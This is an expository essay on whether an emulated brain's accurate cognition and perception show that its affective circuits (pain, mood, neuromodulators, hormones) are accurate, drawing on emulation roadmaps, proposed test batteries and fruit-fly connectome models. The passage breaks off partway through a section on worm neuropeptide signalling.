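# Does accurate cognition and perception in a brain emulation show that its affective circuits are accurate?

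## Brain emulation, task performance and affect: the question

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the processes inside it. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail, work out which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and run the result as software. Nobody has done this for a human brain, and according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, it is likely a few decades off. Researchers have early models of much smaller nervous systems, such as a worm's and a fruit fly's.

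Memory, perception, reasoning and movement are easy to score, so they would be the obvious abilities to check in an emulation of a person. Task fidelity is how closely the emulation matches the original on these. An emulation could have high task fidelity and still get affect wrong. Affect is the goodness or badness of a state, felt or functional, together with its intensity, and it includes pain, pleasure, fear and mood. Much of it depends on small, deep brain regions and on slow chemical signals that tests of memory and perception do not measure directly. The question is how much high task fidelity reveals about those systems.

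### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that came out of an Oxford workshop, separated two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. They also gave a formal version. Let x be the state of the brain at a moment, I its inputs and O its outputs. Then

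x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries the brain from one state to the next and g the rule that turns states into outputs. A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the two runs diverged, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard on which the model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise.

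*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still uses this distinction and illustrates it with a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. That includes affect, since a miserable person can write a cheerful diary.

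*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) distinguishes more strictly between a simulation, which shares only mathematical structure with its target, and a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and runs on the same relevant causal processes. Under this distinction, software on ordinary hardware would presumably be a simulation, however good its F.

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, if F equals f across the whole brain, in enough detail to capture everything that affect depends on, then the model's affective circuits are accurate and nothing remains to infer. But engineers know f only in part, although they can read F off their own code, so they can only compare outputs on the inputs they tried. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow different levels of detail in different parts of the system, so a team could model the cortex finely and the brainstem coarsely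 and still call the result an emulation.

### The roadmap's success levels

Sandberg and Bostrom grade progress on a ladder of nine rungs.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list together, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
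| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of the species' typical behaviour and learning capacity |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
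| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have produced |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

No level specifically tests affect. Level 3 touches it indirectly, because sleep and waking depend on brainstem systems that also shape mood, so a model that reached level 3 would already have part of those systems right. Levels 4 and 5 rest on behaviour, learning, memories and skills. Level 5 also requires correct "internal" responses, which could be read generously to include fear and mood. But the model's activity only has to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's does. An emulation of a lifelong worrier could stop worrying, or worry twice as much, and still resemble her more than it resembled anyone else.

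Subjective states first appear at level 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom describe levels 6a, 6b and 6c as poorly understood and hard to operationalise, think it "not obvious" how far levels 4 and 5 entail them, and set them aside. But they hold that if mental states depend wholly on physical ones, a sufficiently detailed level 3 model would also achieve some or all of the higher levels. A simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be detailed enough, though they consider that much detail excessive.

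The answer depends a good deal on how detailed the emulation is. Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate scale of eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. At level 4 the model contains neurons that fire and synapses that change. Modulation states, the settings that chemicals such as serotonin impose on a neuron, are included only from level 5, and concentrations of neurotransmitters only from level 6. An emulation at the lower end of the range the experts thought adequate would therefore not explicitly represent some of the main mechanisms of mood.

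*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the same project by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is no stricter on this point. It requires a "minimal brain emulation" to have nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a diversity of cell types and at least a simple spiking-scale model of each neuron, but it sets no requirement for neuromodulators or hormones. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* has stricter requirements for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which must include interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback.

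### Four things people mean by affect

When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat and send signals up the spinal cord about where the heat is and how hot. This is sensory detection. The person snatches the hand away, cradles it, sweats, and is wary of the pan afterwards, which is all emotional behaviour. Saying "That really hurts," perhaps with a rating out of ten, is report. The hurting itself is the feeling.

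Detection, feeling, behaviour and report usually occur together, but they can occur separately, so one can't always stand in for the others. A spinal reflex can pull a leg away from a pinprick in someone whose spinal injury blocks all feeling below the waist. An actor can produce the behaviour and the report without the feeling, and a stoic can have the feeling without showing or reporting it. Experiments on rats provide evidence about detection and behaviour but not report, while much of the evidence from human patients consists of reports. No instrument measures feeling directly.

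An emulation's verbal reports of its feelings deserve particular suspicion. An adult's speech circuits have had decades of practice at producing "that hurts" when a hand touches a hot pan, and a faithful copy of them might keep producing the sentence from habit and context even if the affective circuits that once prompted it were emulated inaccurately.

Affective fidelity is how closely an emulation's affective circuits match the original's in structure, dynamics and effects. We can ask about it without first settling the dispute over whether software can feel anything. Someone who doubts that an emulation could feel pain can still ask whether its pain circuits do what the original's did.

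### The systems that set affect

The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and small clusters of neurons within it, called arousal nuclei, set how awake and alert the rest of the brain is. Damage to the upper brainstem can leave a person in a coma even if the cortex is largely unharmed. Another brainstem region, the periaqueductal grey, helps to organise freezing and flight, and can turn down pain signals where they enter the spinal cord. These structures are tiny. The locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, has some tens of thousands of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "whole brain" model as one that includes 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume, and a model could meet that definition without including the locus coeruleus.

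The hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, sleep, sexual behaviour and the stress response. It acts on the body through nerves and the pituitary gland. Sandberg and Bostrom note that most chemical signals from the body go unnoticed unless they influence a region such as the hypothalamus and produce hunger or thirst. *Cognition and Emotion* (2010) similarly states that the great majority of the body's self-regulation evokes no emotion. A model could therefore keep salt and temperature in balance, and we still would not know whether its thirst was unpleasant to the right degree.

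The monoamines serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline are neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond rather than simply exciting or inhibiting them. Small groups of cells, mostly in the brainstem, make them and send fibres across most of the brain, where much of the released chemical diffuses to receptors some distance away. Monoamines shift firing thresholds and learning rates, often through slow chemical cascades inside the receiving cell. Many antidepressants act on serotonin or noradrenaline, and dopamine is closely tied to motivation. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that an emulation probably has to model all such modulatory interactions, because they affect "mood, consciousness, learning and perception". Since learning and perception are affected, some errors in these systems ought to show up in task scores.

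Neuropeptides are small protein-like signals that neurons often release outside synapses. The brain's own opioids, which belong to this group, can push affect in opposite directions. Endorphins act on the same receptors as morphine and relieve pain, while dynorphin acts mainly on a receptor that tends to produce unease and low mood. Oxytocin contributes to attachment, and other peptides contribute to stress and wakefulness. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 known neuromodulators, a number that was still rising.

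Circulating hormones reach the brain through the blood, from glands outside it. Under stress, the hypothalamus signals through the pituitary to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol. Cortisol enters the brain, changes which genes neurons express, and acts on the hypothalamus to slow its own release. Thyroid and sex hormones also influence mood, over days or weeks. An emulation needs some model of the body to supply these hormones. Sandberg and Bostrom rated a simulated chemical environment as "somewhat likely" to be necessary, and Schons leaves hormones out of his guide.

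Affective circuits extend to the amygdala and to parts of the cortex as well, and theorists disagree about which of these regions feeling requires.

### The inference from task fidelity to affective fidelity

The inference at issue, transfer for short, runs as follows.

1. The emulation matches the original on a broad range of tests of memory, perception, reasoning and movement.
2. A model matches that broadly only if it reproduces the internal dynamics behind the performance, and does not merely copy the outputs.
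3. A model that reproduces those dynamics also gets the affective circuits right.
4. Therefore the emulation's affective circuits match the original's.

The second premise is easier to defend. The diary model fails outside its own domain, and the more varied and unusual the tests, the fewer ways there are to pass them by imitation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, look to functional tests to decide how much detail an emulation needs. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. One might support it by arguing that cognition depends on affect, so errors in affect would impair cognition, or that the same scan and modelling methods produced both, so accurate cognition is a sign of accurate affect. Some people who think about the welfare of emulations favour the dependence argument. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*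 (2025) discusses a hypothetical emulation named Emma and holds that building her with a disabled pain centre would likely impair her ability to function. If so, missing pain would affect her performance, but nobody has tested this prediction on an emulation.

Accurate cognition and perception do not prove that an emulation's affective circuits are accurate, and hardly anyone needs them to. Their strength as evidence depends on how often an emulation with inaccurate affective circuits would pass the same cognitive and perceptual tests. Suppose that an observer starts at even odds, and that an emulation with accurate affective circuits would pass 95 per cent of the time. If one with inaccurate circuits would pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass raises the observer's confidence that the circuits are accurate only from 50 to about 54 per cent. If it would pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass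 raises that confidence to about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but the dispute is over which case is closer to the truth.

### Four ways to fail with the scores intact

An emulation without affect could still recognise the hot pan, recall that hot pans burn and remove its hand, with no state that plays the role of pain. The absence might be deliberate. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out their pain systems, as a precaution.

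Affect could be blunted, so that grief and delight still occur but are much weaker than before. This may be the hardest failure to notice from outside, because each emotion would still be pleasant or unpleasant as before and would still arise in the same situations.

An emulation's affect could differ in kind from the original's. A model that confused the effects of dynorphin with those of endorphin might produce unease where the original felt relief. Timing errors could do this too, turning a fright that should fade in a minute into a mood lasting weeks.

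Affect could also be stronger than in the original, because many of the parts a model might leave out restrain affect. Opioids and the periaqueductal grey damp pain, and cortisol limits its own release. If an emulation omits one of these mechanisms but keeps those that produce pain or stress, the same event would cause more pain or stress than in the original brain.

This last failure, excess pain, matters most for welfare because it adds suffering that the emulation may be unable to stop. Absent or blunted affect doesn't add pain, though it can be a grave loss, especially to someone who hoped to survive as the emulation and enjoy it. Fainting, exhaustion and death put some limits on pain in a living body, but software need not have any of these limits. It can also run for a very long time and in many copies, each with the same fault.

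The usual safeguards are also weakest here. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals, and in Live Science he advises assuming that they might be as sentient as the real ones. The analogy gives the wrong answer when the emulation suffers more than the original could, since a procedure that is mild for a mouse may not be mild for a badly modelled mouse. We can't rely on the developer to notice either. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* observes that during training Emma would pass through states well outside the normal human range, where neuroscience offers little guidance, and that her developer's incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering. An emulation with excellent test scores and a calm manner would satisfy that incentive whether or not it was suffering.

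## What tests of emulations measure, and what today's models leave out

No one has emulated a person, but Linssen and Koene have sketched how one might test such an emulation. The emulation and the original person would take the same tests, and an assessor would compare their scores. The scores should match, even where the original did poorly. An emulation of someone with dyslexia, for example, should find reading as hard as she did.

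### The proposed test battery

Some tests would compare the emulation's firing with recordings from brains. They would measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes vary, how strongly the activity of different neurons is correlated, whether particular patterns of spikes recur, how synchronously cells fire, and how the network responds to stimuli. These comparisons can expose faults in the software as well as in the model. For example, if the program advances time in steps that are too long, neurons can show synchrony that gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

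Engineers could apply these measures to the locus coeruleus or the hypothalamus, but Linssen and Koene do not single out any region. A statistic averaged over the whole brain would barely change if a cluster as small as the locus coeruleus malfunctioned. The comparison also needs recordings from living brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that detailed recordings from people come only from clinical settings and sample very small volumes.

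The other tests are ones psychologists already give to people. Linssen and Koene group them by skill, but the main examples below are sorted by their bearing on affect.

| Domain | Examples | Bearing on affect |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and space | Visual acuity, mazes, rotating an object in the mind | None |
| Memory | Delayed matching (recognising a figure after a pause), N-back (spotting an item that repeats the one N places earlier), personal memories | Slight: a personal memory can be emotional, but the score is for retrieving it |
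| Control and planning | Stroop (naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour), Wisconsin Card Sorting (adapting to a sorting rule that changes), Tower of London (planning moves) | Indirect: card sorting requires a response to negative feedback |
| Language | Vocabulary, grammar, story retelling, tone of voice, judging whether a text is positive or negative | Recognising and expressing emotion |
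| Movement | Peg boards, typing, playing an instrument | None |
| Social cognition | Working out what other people think, helpful behaviour | Understanding emotion in others |
| Personality | Trait questionnaires | Self-reported habits of mood |
| Mystical experience | Mystical Experience Questionnaire, Spiritual Transformation Scale | Self-reported feelings |

Tests of social cognition, personality and mystical experience come closest to measuring affect. But an emulation that kept the original's knowledge of people could work out that a friend is hurt without feeling anything. Personality questionnaires do cover feelings, but an emulation could answer them from memory. An emulation of a lifelong worrier could report worrying whether or not it still does.

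The Mystical Experience Questionnaire is an exception because it asks how someone felt during a particular episode, including how pleasant it was. Linssen and Koene suggest that simulated drugs, meditation or ritual could induce such an episode. Psilocybin, the drug researchers used to validate the questionnaire, acts mainly through a serotonin receptor, so an emulation with a badly modelled serotonin system might well respond differently from the original. Of the tests in the battery, this one comes closest to testing an affective system directly, though that seems to be unintentional.

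Linssen and Koene also expect personality, needs and desires to shift as a natural result of losing a biological body, and they suggest giving the tests straight after the upload to limit this confound. That is sensible for memory and language. When testing affect, however, a tester could blame the shock of uploading for a mood change caused by a modelling fault, and a test on the first day cannot detect a mood that goes wrong over several weeks.

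They write that there is no canonical set of tests, that it is unclear which tests are needed or what score is good enough, and that even a comprehensive battery is "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They add that some biological processes could have effects that are very hard to detect in behaviour without specific testing.

Linssen and Koene also warn that emulations that use less computation could predispose their subjects to mental disorders, or create disorders that do not exist in nature. They cite a philosophical paper but have no data. None of their example tests screens for depression, anxiety or chronic pain, so an emulation with one of these conditions might still match the original on much of the list. They offer the list as an illustration, and a fuller battery could easily include a mood inventory, although that would again rely on self-report.

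### No agreed standard

Zanichelli and colleagues name the lack of standardised evaluation criteria as one of three field-wide challenges. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on mapping the brain's wiring, likewise says that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. The first standard benchmarks test how well a model predicts upcoming neural activity from past activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluators to also check behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interventions, such as activating chosen neurons.

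Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's outputs on the complexity of its behaviour, how much of a personality it shows, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. They have no scale for affect, but their scales for internal structure include one for neuromodulation. Its levels are no modulators, a single one such as dopamine, several that interact, and a complex system with feedback. When they rated existing models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them. They conclude that modellers still largely omit neuromodulation, and they consider it an open empirical question whether a faithful emulation needs it.

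The most thorough recent assessment of the field leaves ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality out of scope and, by its own account, covers neuromodulation only briefly. That is reasonable in a technical survey, but it means the assessment does not address whether accuracy in cognition and perception transfers to affective circuits.

### A fly brain that feeds and grooms

The fruit fly makes the best worked case, because researchers can test a model's predictions on living flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model from FlyWire, an electron-microscope connectome of an adult fly's brain. It has about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which means that its voltage rises with excitatory input, leaks back towards a resting level,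 and triggers a spike and a reset if it reaches a threshold. For a neuron i with voltage v and synaptic input g, the equations are

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T and dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ,

where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Whenever another neuron j fires, g_i jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from j to i. The jump is positive if j's predicted transmitter excites and negative if it inhibits. Shiu and colleagues left only the 0.275 free and took the other values from earlier work on flies.

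In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the model's state X consists of little more than v and g for each neuron, and both fade within a fraction of a second once input stops. X has no variable for dopamine level or hunger. Like any other neuron in the model, a dopamine neuron can only raise or lower its targets' voltage for some milliseconds.

Shiu and colleagues tested feeding first. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they drove the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of 100. They then activated 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region in the model and, using light, in living flies. Eleven types made MN9 fire in the model, and ten of those made living flies extend the proboscis.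 Four of the other 95 types also made living flies extend it.

The model also made new predictions. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, though too weakly to stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments on flies confirmed both results. When Shiu and colleagues activated the touch neurons of the antennae in the model, it identified the main cell types already known to control antennal grooming. It also correctly predicted that, in flies, one subgroup of touch neurons would fail to activate a key grooming cell despite making 78 synapses onto it.

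Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that could be checked. The share falls to 84 per cent without the screen of 106 cell types, where "no effect" is usually the right answer because most types do nothing. Either figure is impressive for a model with one free parameter.

Shiu and colleagues say their model leaves out neuromodulation, long-range neuropeptides, internal states, neurons that do not spike, and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). They also assume that each neuron fires only when it receives input. In a real fly, hunger changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons respond. In the model, the experimenter sets those neurons' firing rate, so a simulated starving fly differs from a full one only in that rate.

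One of the model's failures involved a modulatory signal. In living flies, activating a cell type called Usnea extends the proboscis, and silencing it impairs the response to sugar. In the model, Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for the feeding response. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so they reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, but only in Usnea cells. The flies then behaved as they do when Usnea is silenced.

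This case supports both sides of the argument about transfer. Leaving out a class of modulatory signals caused errors that experiments could detect, which supports transfer. But the simulated fly had responded correctly to sugar without a working Usnea. Researchers found the error only by intervening on one cell type at a time and comparing the result with the same intervention in real animals, which nobody would do to a person to check her emulation.

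### The embodied fly from Eon Systems

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, connected this brain model to a simulated body. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's announcement, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain the figure. It matches the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues confirmed. If it comes from there, it does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the embodied model reproduces. About two thirds of those predictions concerned whether activating a given cell type would move the proboscis.

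Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) appeared two days later and is much more cautious. In the company's video the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, walks on and eats. The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. More than a thousand descending neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the model uses a few of them to set turning, speed, grooming and feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each one acts, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out the leg movements. The company calls the model's visual input "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". The company cautions against taking the demonstration as proof that brain structure alone is enough to recover a fly's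 full behaviour.

Outside researchers were more critical, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached a simulation of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly body walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model did better. Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

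If a worm's connectome can drive a fly's walk, a simulated fly's walking is weak evidence that even its motor circuits are accurate, and no evidence about affect. The evidence from feeding and grooming is stronger, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested that part of the wiring against real flies.

Andregg raises the question of welfare. He writes that nobody knows what the fly's experience is and that the company is working to give it a rich environment rather than a test box. The concern is to his credit, but this network has no hunger that food could relieve and no lasting state that a dull box could worsen, so it's hard to see what a richer environment would change for it.

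### Fly models that add dopamine

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, addressed the random-network objection. They used a connectome of 172,433 neurons that covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and connected it to a body through two fixed rules without any training. Their simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources in nine arenas full of obstacles. When they rewired the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections but not its partners, the fly reached 18 per cent, so the score in this test does depend on the measured wiring. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent.

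The results were less successful when the team tested single pathways outside the body. Of the 15 tested pathways with a known role in behaviour, seven met every criterion. Some others worked only after the team added something that a connectome lacks, such as a gap junction or background activity. When the team modelled the smell system directly from the connectome, either of two test odours activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which encode odours for learning, whereas an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The team had to reduce one class of connection to 15 per cent of its strength to bring the figure into a realistic range.

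The researchers then added a dopamine rule to their simulated fly. In flies, Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Dopamine weakens these connections when it arrives together with an odour. Minnick and colleagues call the balance between the two groups of output neurons "valence". With the rule switched on, the simulated fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached.

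*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) added a similar rule to the model of Shiu and colleagues. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odour fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while their response to an unpaired odour changed little. The trained model could learn a second odour 85.5 per cent as strongly as an untrained one, and it kept most of what it had learned about the first. In a test with a simulated body and a rule sensitive to the timing of odour and dopamine, the fly unlearned and relearned its response in all four cycles. The paper is a preprint by one researcher, who has not released the code for the simulated-body test.

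This model has no sensors for pain or shock, so Asis delivered "punishment" by directly stimulating 12 dopamine neurons, which also works as punishment in living flies. His simulated fly therefore learns to avoid an odour without detecting any harm, but in a test of learned avoidance it would look much like a real fly that had received a shock.

Reward has a similar gap. Asis could not test reward learning because sugar did not activate the reward dopamine neurons in his version of the fly model. The same version fully reproduced eight of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues and partly reproduced three others. A fly model can therefore get most of the established taste and grooming results right even when sugar does not activate its reward neurons. Asis attributes the gap to his settings and cites work by Christie and colleagues that traced sweet taste to the reward neurons in the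 same underlying model.

Another of his choices affected which neurons produced the learned change. He had dropped every connection of fewer than five synapses, and the change then came entirely from approach neurons falling silent. When he kept the small connections, the avoidance neurons also became more active. The odour lost its appeal in both versions, so testing only whether the fly had learned would not distinguish them.

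In both teams' models, dopamine only changes the strength of one set of synapses. It does not make the simulated fly more alert or eager, or produce a lasting state like a mood. On the scale of Zanichelli and colleagues, these models would presumably count as having a single modulator. Both still lack hormones and neuropeptides.

### Worms, fish and mice

Biologists have had a connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 300 neurons, since 1986. BAAIWorm (2024), the most advanced simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, models 136 of those neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and its body zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. Real worms also switch between roaming (travelling fast and rarely turning) and dwelling (moving slowly and turning often). Serotonin and a neuropeptide help set how long each state lasts. The worm's genome encodes more than 300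 neuropeptides, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes any of them. Davy Deng, another doctoral student whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, thinks the failure to emulate the worm suggests that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information.

Models of larval zebrafish are of two kinds. One, simZFish, reproduces a single behaviour, using vision to hold position in moving water, and a robot running the same controller can do it too. The other kind learns from recordings of neural activity. Immer and colleagues trained a network on about 1.4 hours of activity from roughly 70,000 neurons in one fish, and it predicts the next moments of that activity, less accurately the further ahead it predicts. The training data reflect whatever neuromodulators did to the fish's brain during the session, but the network has no separate representation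 of them. It reproduces recorded activity rather than the mechanisms behind it, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

Today's models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. One example from the Allen Institute is a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, out of 70 million in the whole brain. Such a column contains none of the brainstem or hypothalamic cells that matter most for affect, so their accuracy can't be tested. Scientists estimate that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away.

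### Why short tests reveal so little

The fly models pass sensorimotor tests, even though the modellers say they left out the signals that affect depends on. Passing such tests therefore barely changes the odds that a model's affective circuits are accurate.

But these behaviours are short and close to reflexes: extending a proboscis, wiping an antenna, walking up to a smell. Asis presented each odour for 300 milliseconds. Over a longer period, a fly that has eaten its fill should lose interest in sugar, whereas in Shiu and colleagues' model MN9 would keep firing for as long as the sugar neurons were stimulated. Eon Systems lists hunger, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience among the things that change how a fly responds to the same stimulus. A test that followed a simulated fly for a day would probably show that all of these effects are missing.

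The tests that Linssen and Koene propose for people take minutes or hours rather than weeks, but they demand far more than a proboscis reflex does. Nobody knows whether an emulation without neuromodulators could pass them, though one of Linssen and Koene's own examples suggests that it might struggle. They report that people with a common variant of the COMT gene, whose protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, do better on tests of working memory. If such a small difference in dopamine affects working memory, leaving dopamine out altogether ought to lower an emulation's N-back score.

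## What a wiring diagram misses in brainstem, neuromodulatory and hormonal systems

The fly models leave out most modulators partly because modellers build them from connectomes, which contain very little information about modulators. To make a connectome, researchers usually cut preserved tissue into thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The images show cell membranes, the synapses where neurons meet, and vesicles, the packets in which neurons store their signalling chemicals. From these, a modeller can tell which neurons connect and estimate how strongly. That is a good part of what a model needs for a fast synapse between two cortical cells, but a much smaller part of what it needs for a fibre from the raphe nuclei, the brainstem clusters that supply most of the brain's serotonin.

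### From a serotonin fibre to its effect

The image is not enough to determine which transmitters the fibre releases. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that some raphe neurons release both serotonin and glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain source of dopamine, release two or more of dopamine, glutamate and the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

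A wiring diagram also doesn't show which receptors the receiving cell has. People have more than a dozen kinds of serotonin receptor. One common kind makes a neuron less likely to fire and another makes it more likely, but the membrane looks much the same with either. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the shape of a synapse might reveal whether it excites or inhibits, but found it unclear how much shape reveals about its strength or the type of neuromodulator.

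Much of the serotonin never crosses a synapse, because many release sites on raphe fibres have no receiving cell directly opposite. Neurons can also release neuropeptides from almost any part, including the dendrites, which normally receive signals. The dense-core vesicles that hold peptides appear as dark dots under an electron microscope, so a modeller can see that a cell stores peptides but not where they will act.

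Volume transmission is the spread of a chemical through the fluid outside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the gaps between cells are about 20 nanometres wide and make up about a fifth of the brain's volume. They cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away and had a half-life of 100 milliseconds. Cortex has very roughly one synapse per cubic micrometre, so a sphere of that radius contains about 30,000 synapses, while a connectome would list only the few cells that the release site touches.

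The receptors for most modulators work slowly. Fast synapses mostly use ionotropic receptors, which are channels that open when the transmitter binds and let ions through for some milliseconds. Most modulators act on metabotropic receptors, which work through chemical reactions inside the cell. When serotonin binds to one, the receptor activates a protein that switches enzymes on or off. This changes the level of small messenger molecules, which cause other enzymes to attach phosphate groups to ion channels and other proteins. The effect on firing or learning can last for seconds or hours.

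In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms work, describes a case involving an unpleasant feeling. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after some days. In the insular cortex, a new taste starts two molecular processes 15 to 30 minutes after the meal. One unwinds after about three hours and the other after about eight. Recordings from these neurons would make no sense to anyone who assumed that only the last few seconds matter.

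Some cascades reach the cell's nucleus and change which genes the neuron uses, including the genes for its own receptors, so the same dose of serotonin can have a different effect a week later. The scan shows the blood vessel but not how much of the hormone cortisol was in it, and the scan may not include the gland that made the cortisol.

It's easy to write down what a model would need. To add a single modulator to the fly model of Shiu and colleagues in the crudest way, a modeller would track its concentration m_i around each neuron i and let that concentration scale the fixed jump of 0.275 millivolts per synapse:

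dm_i/dt = Σ_j k_ij s_j − m_i / τ_m and jump = 0.275 (1 + a_i m_i).

Here s_j is the firing rate of a releasing neuron j, k_ij is how much of its output reaches neuron i, τ_m is how long the chemical lingers, and a_i is the strength and direction of neuron i's response. A connectome gives the positions of the cells, which help to estimate k_ij, but it doesn't give τ_m or a_i. If a_i has the wrong sign, the modulator inhibits cells that it should excite. Modeling a real cascade would take several more equations per cell for each modulator.

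### How well wiring predicts signalling in a worm

Two studies published in November 2023 measured what a wiring diagram misses in the worm *C. elegans*. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped which of the worm's neurons could signal to which others by neuropeptide. They linked two neurons if the first expresses the gene for a peptide, the second expresses a receptor that responds to that peptide, and the two lie close enough together. To match peptides to receptors, they used a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible pairings and kept 92 pairs of genes whose products interact at low concentrations.

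The team had to decide how far a peptide can travel. Their strictest rule assumed that peptides in the worm's main nerve bundle reach only neurons touching the releasing cell. But 21 of the 23 receptors they checked were present in at least one neuron that touched no source of the matching peptide. Under the strict rule, the receptors in those neurons would have nothing to detect, so the team dropped it and used two looser rules.

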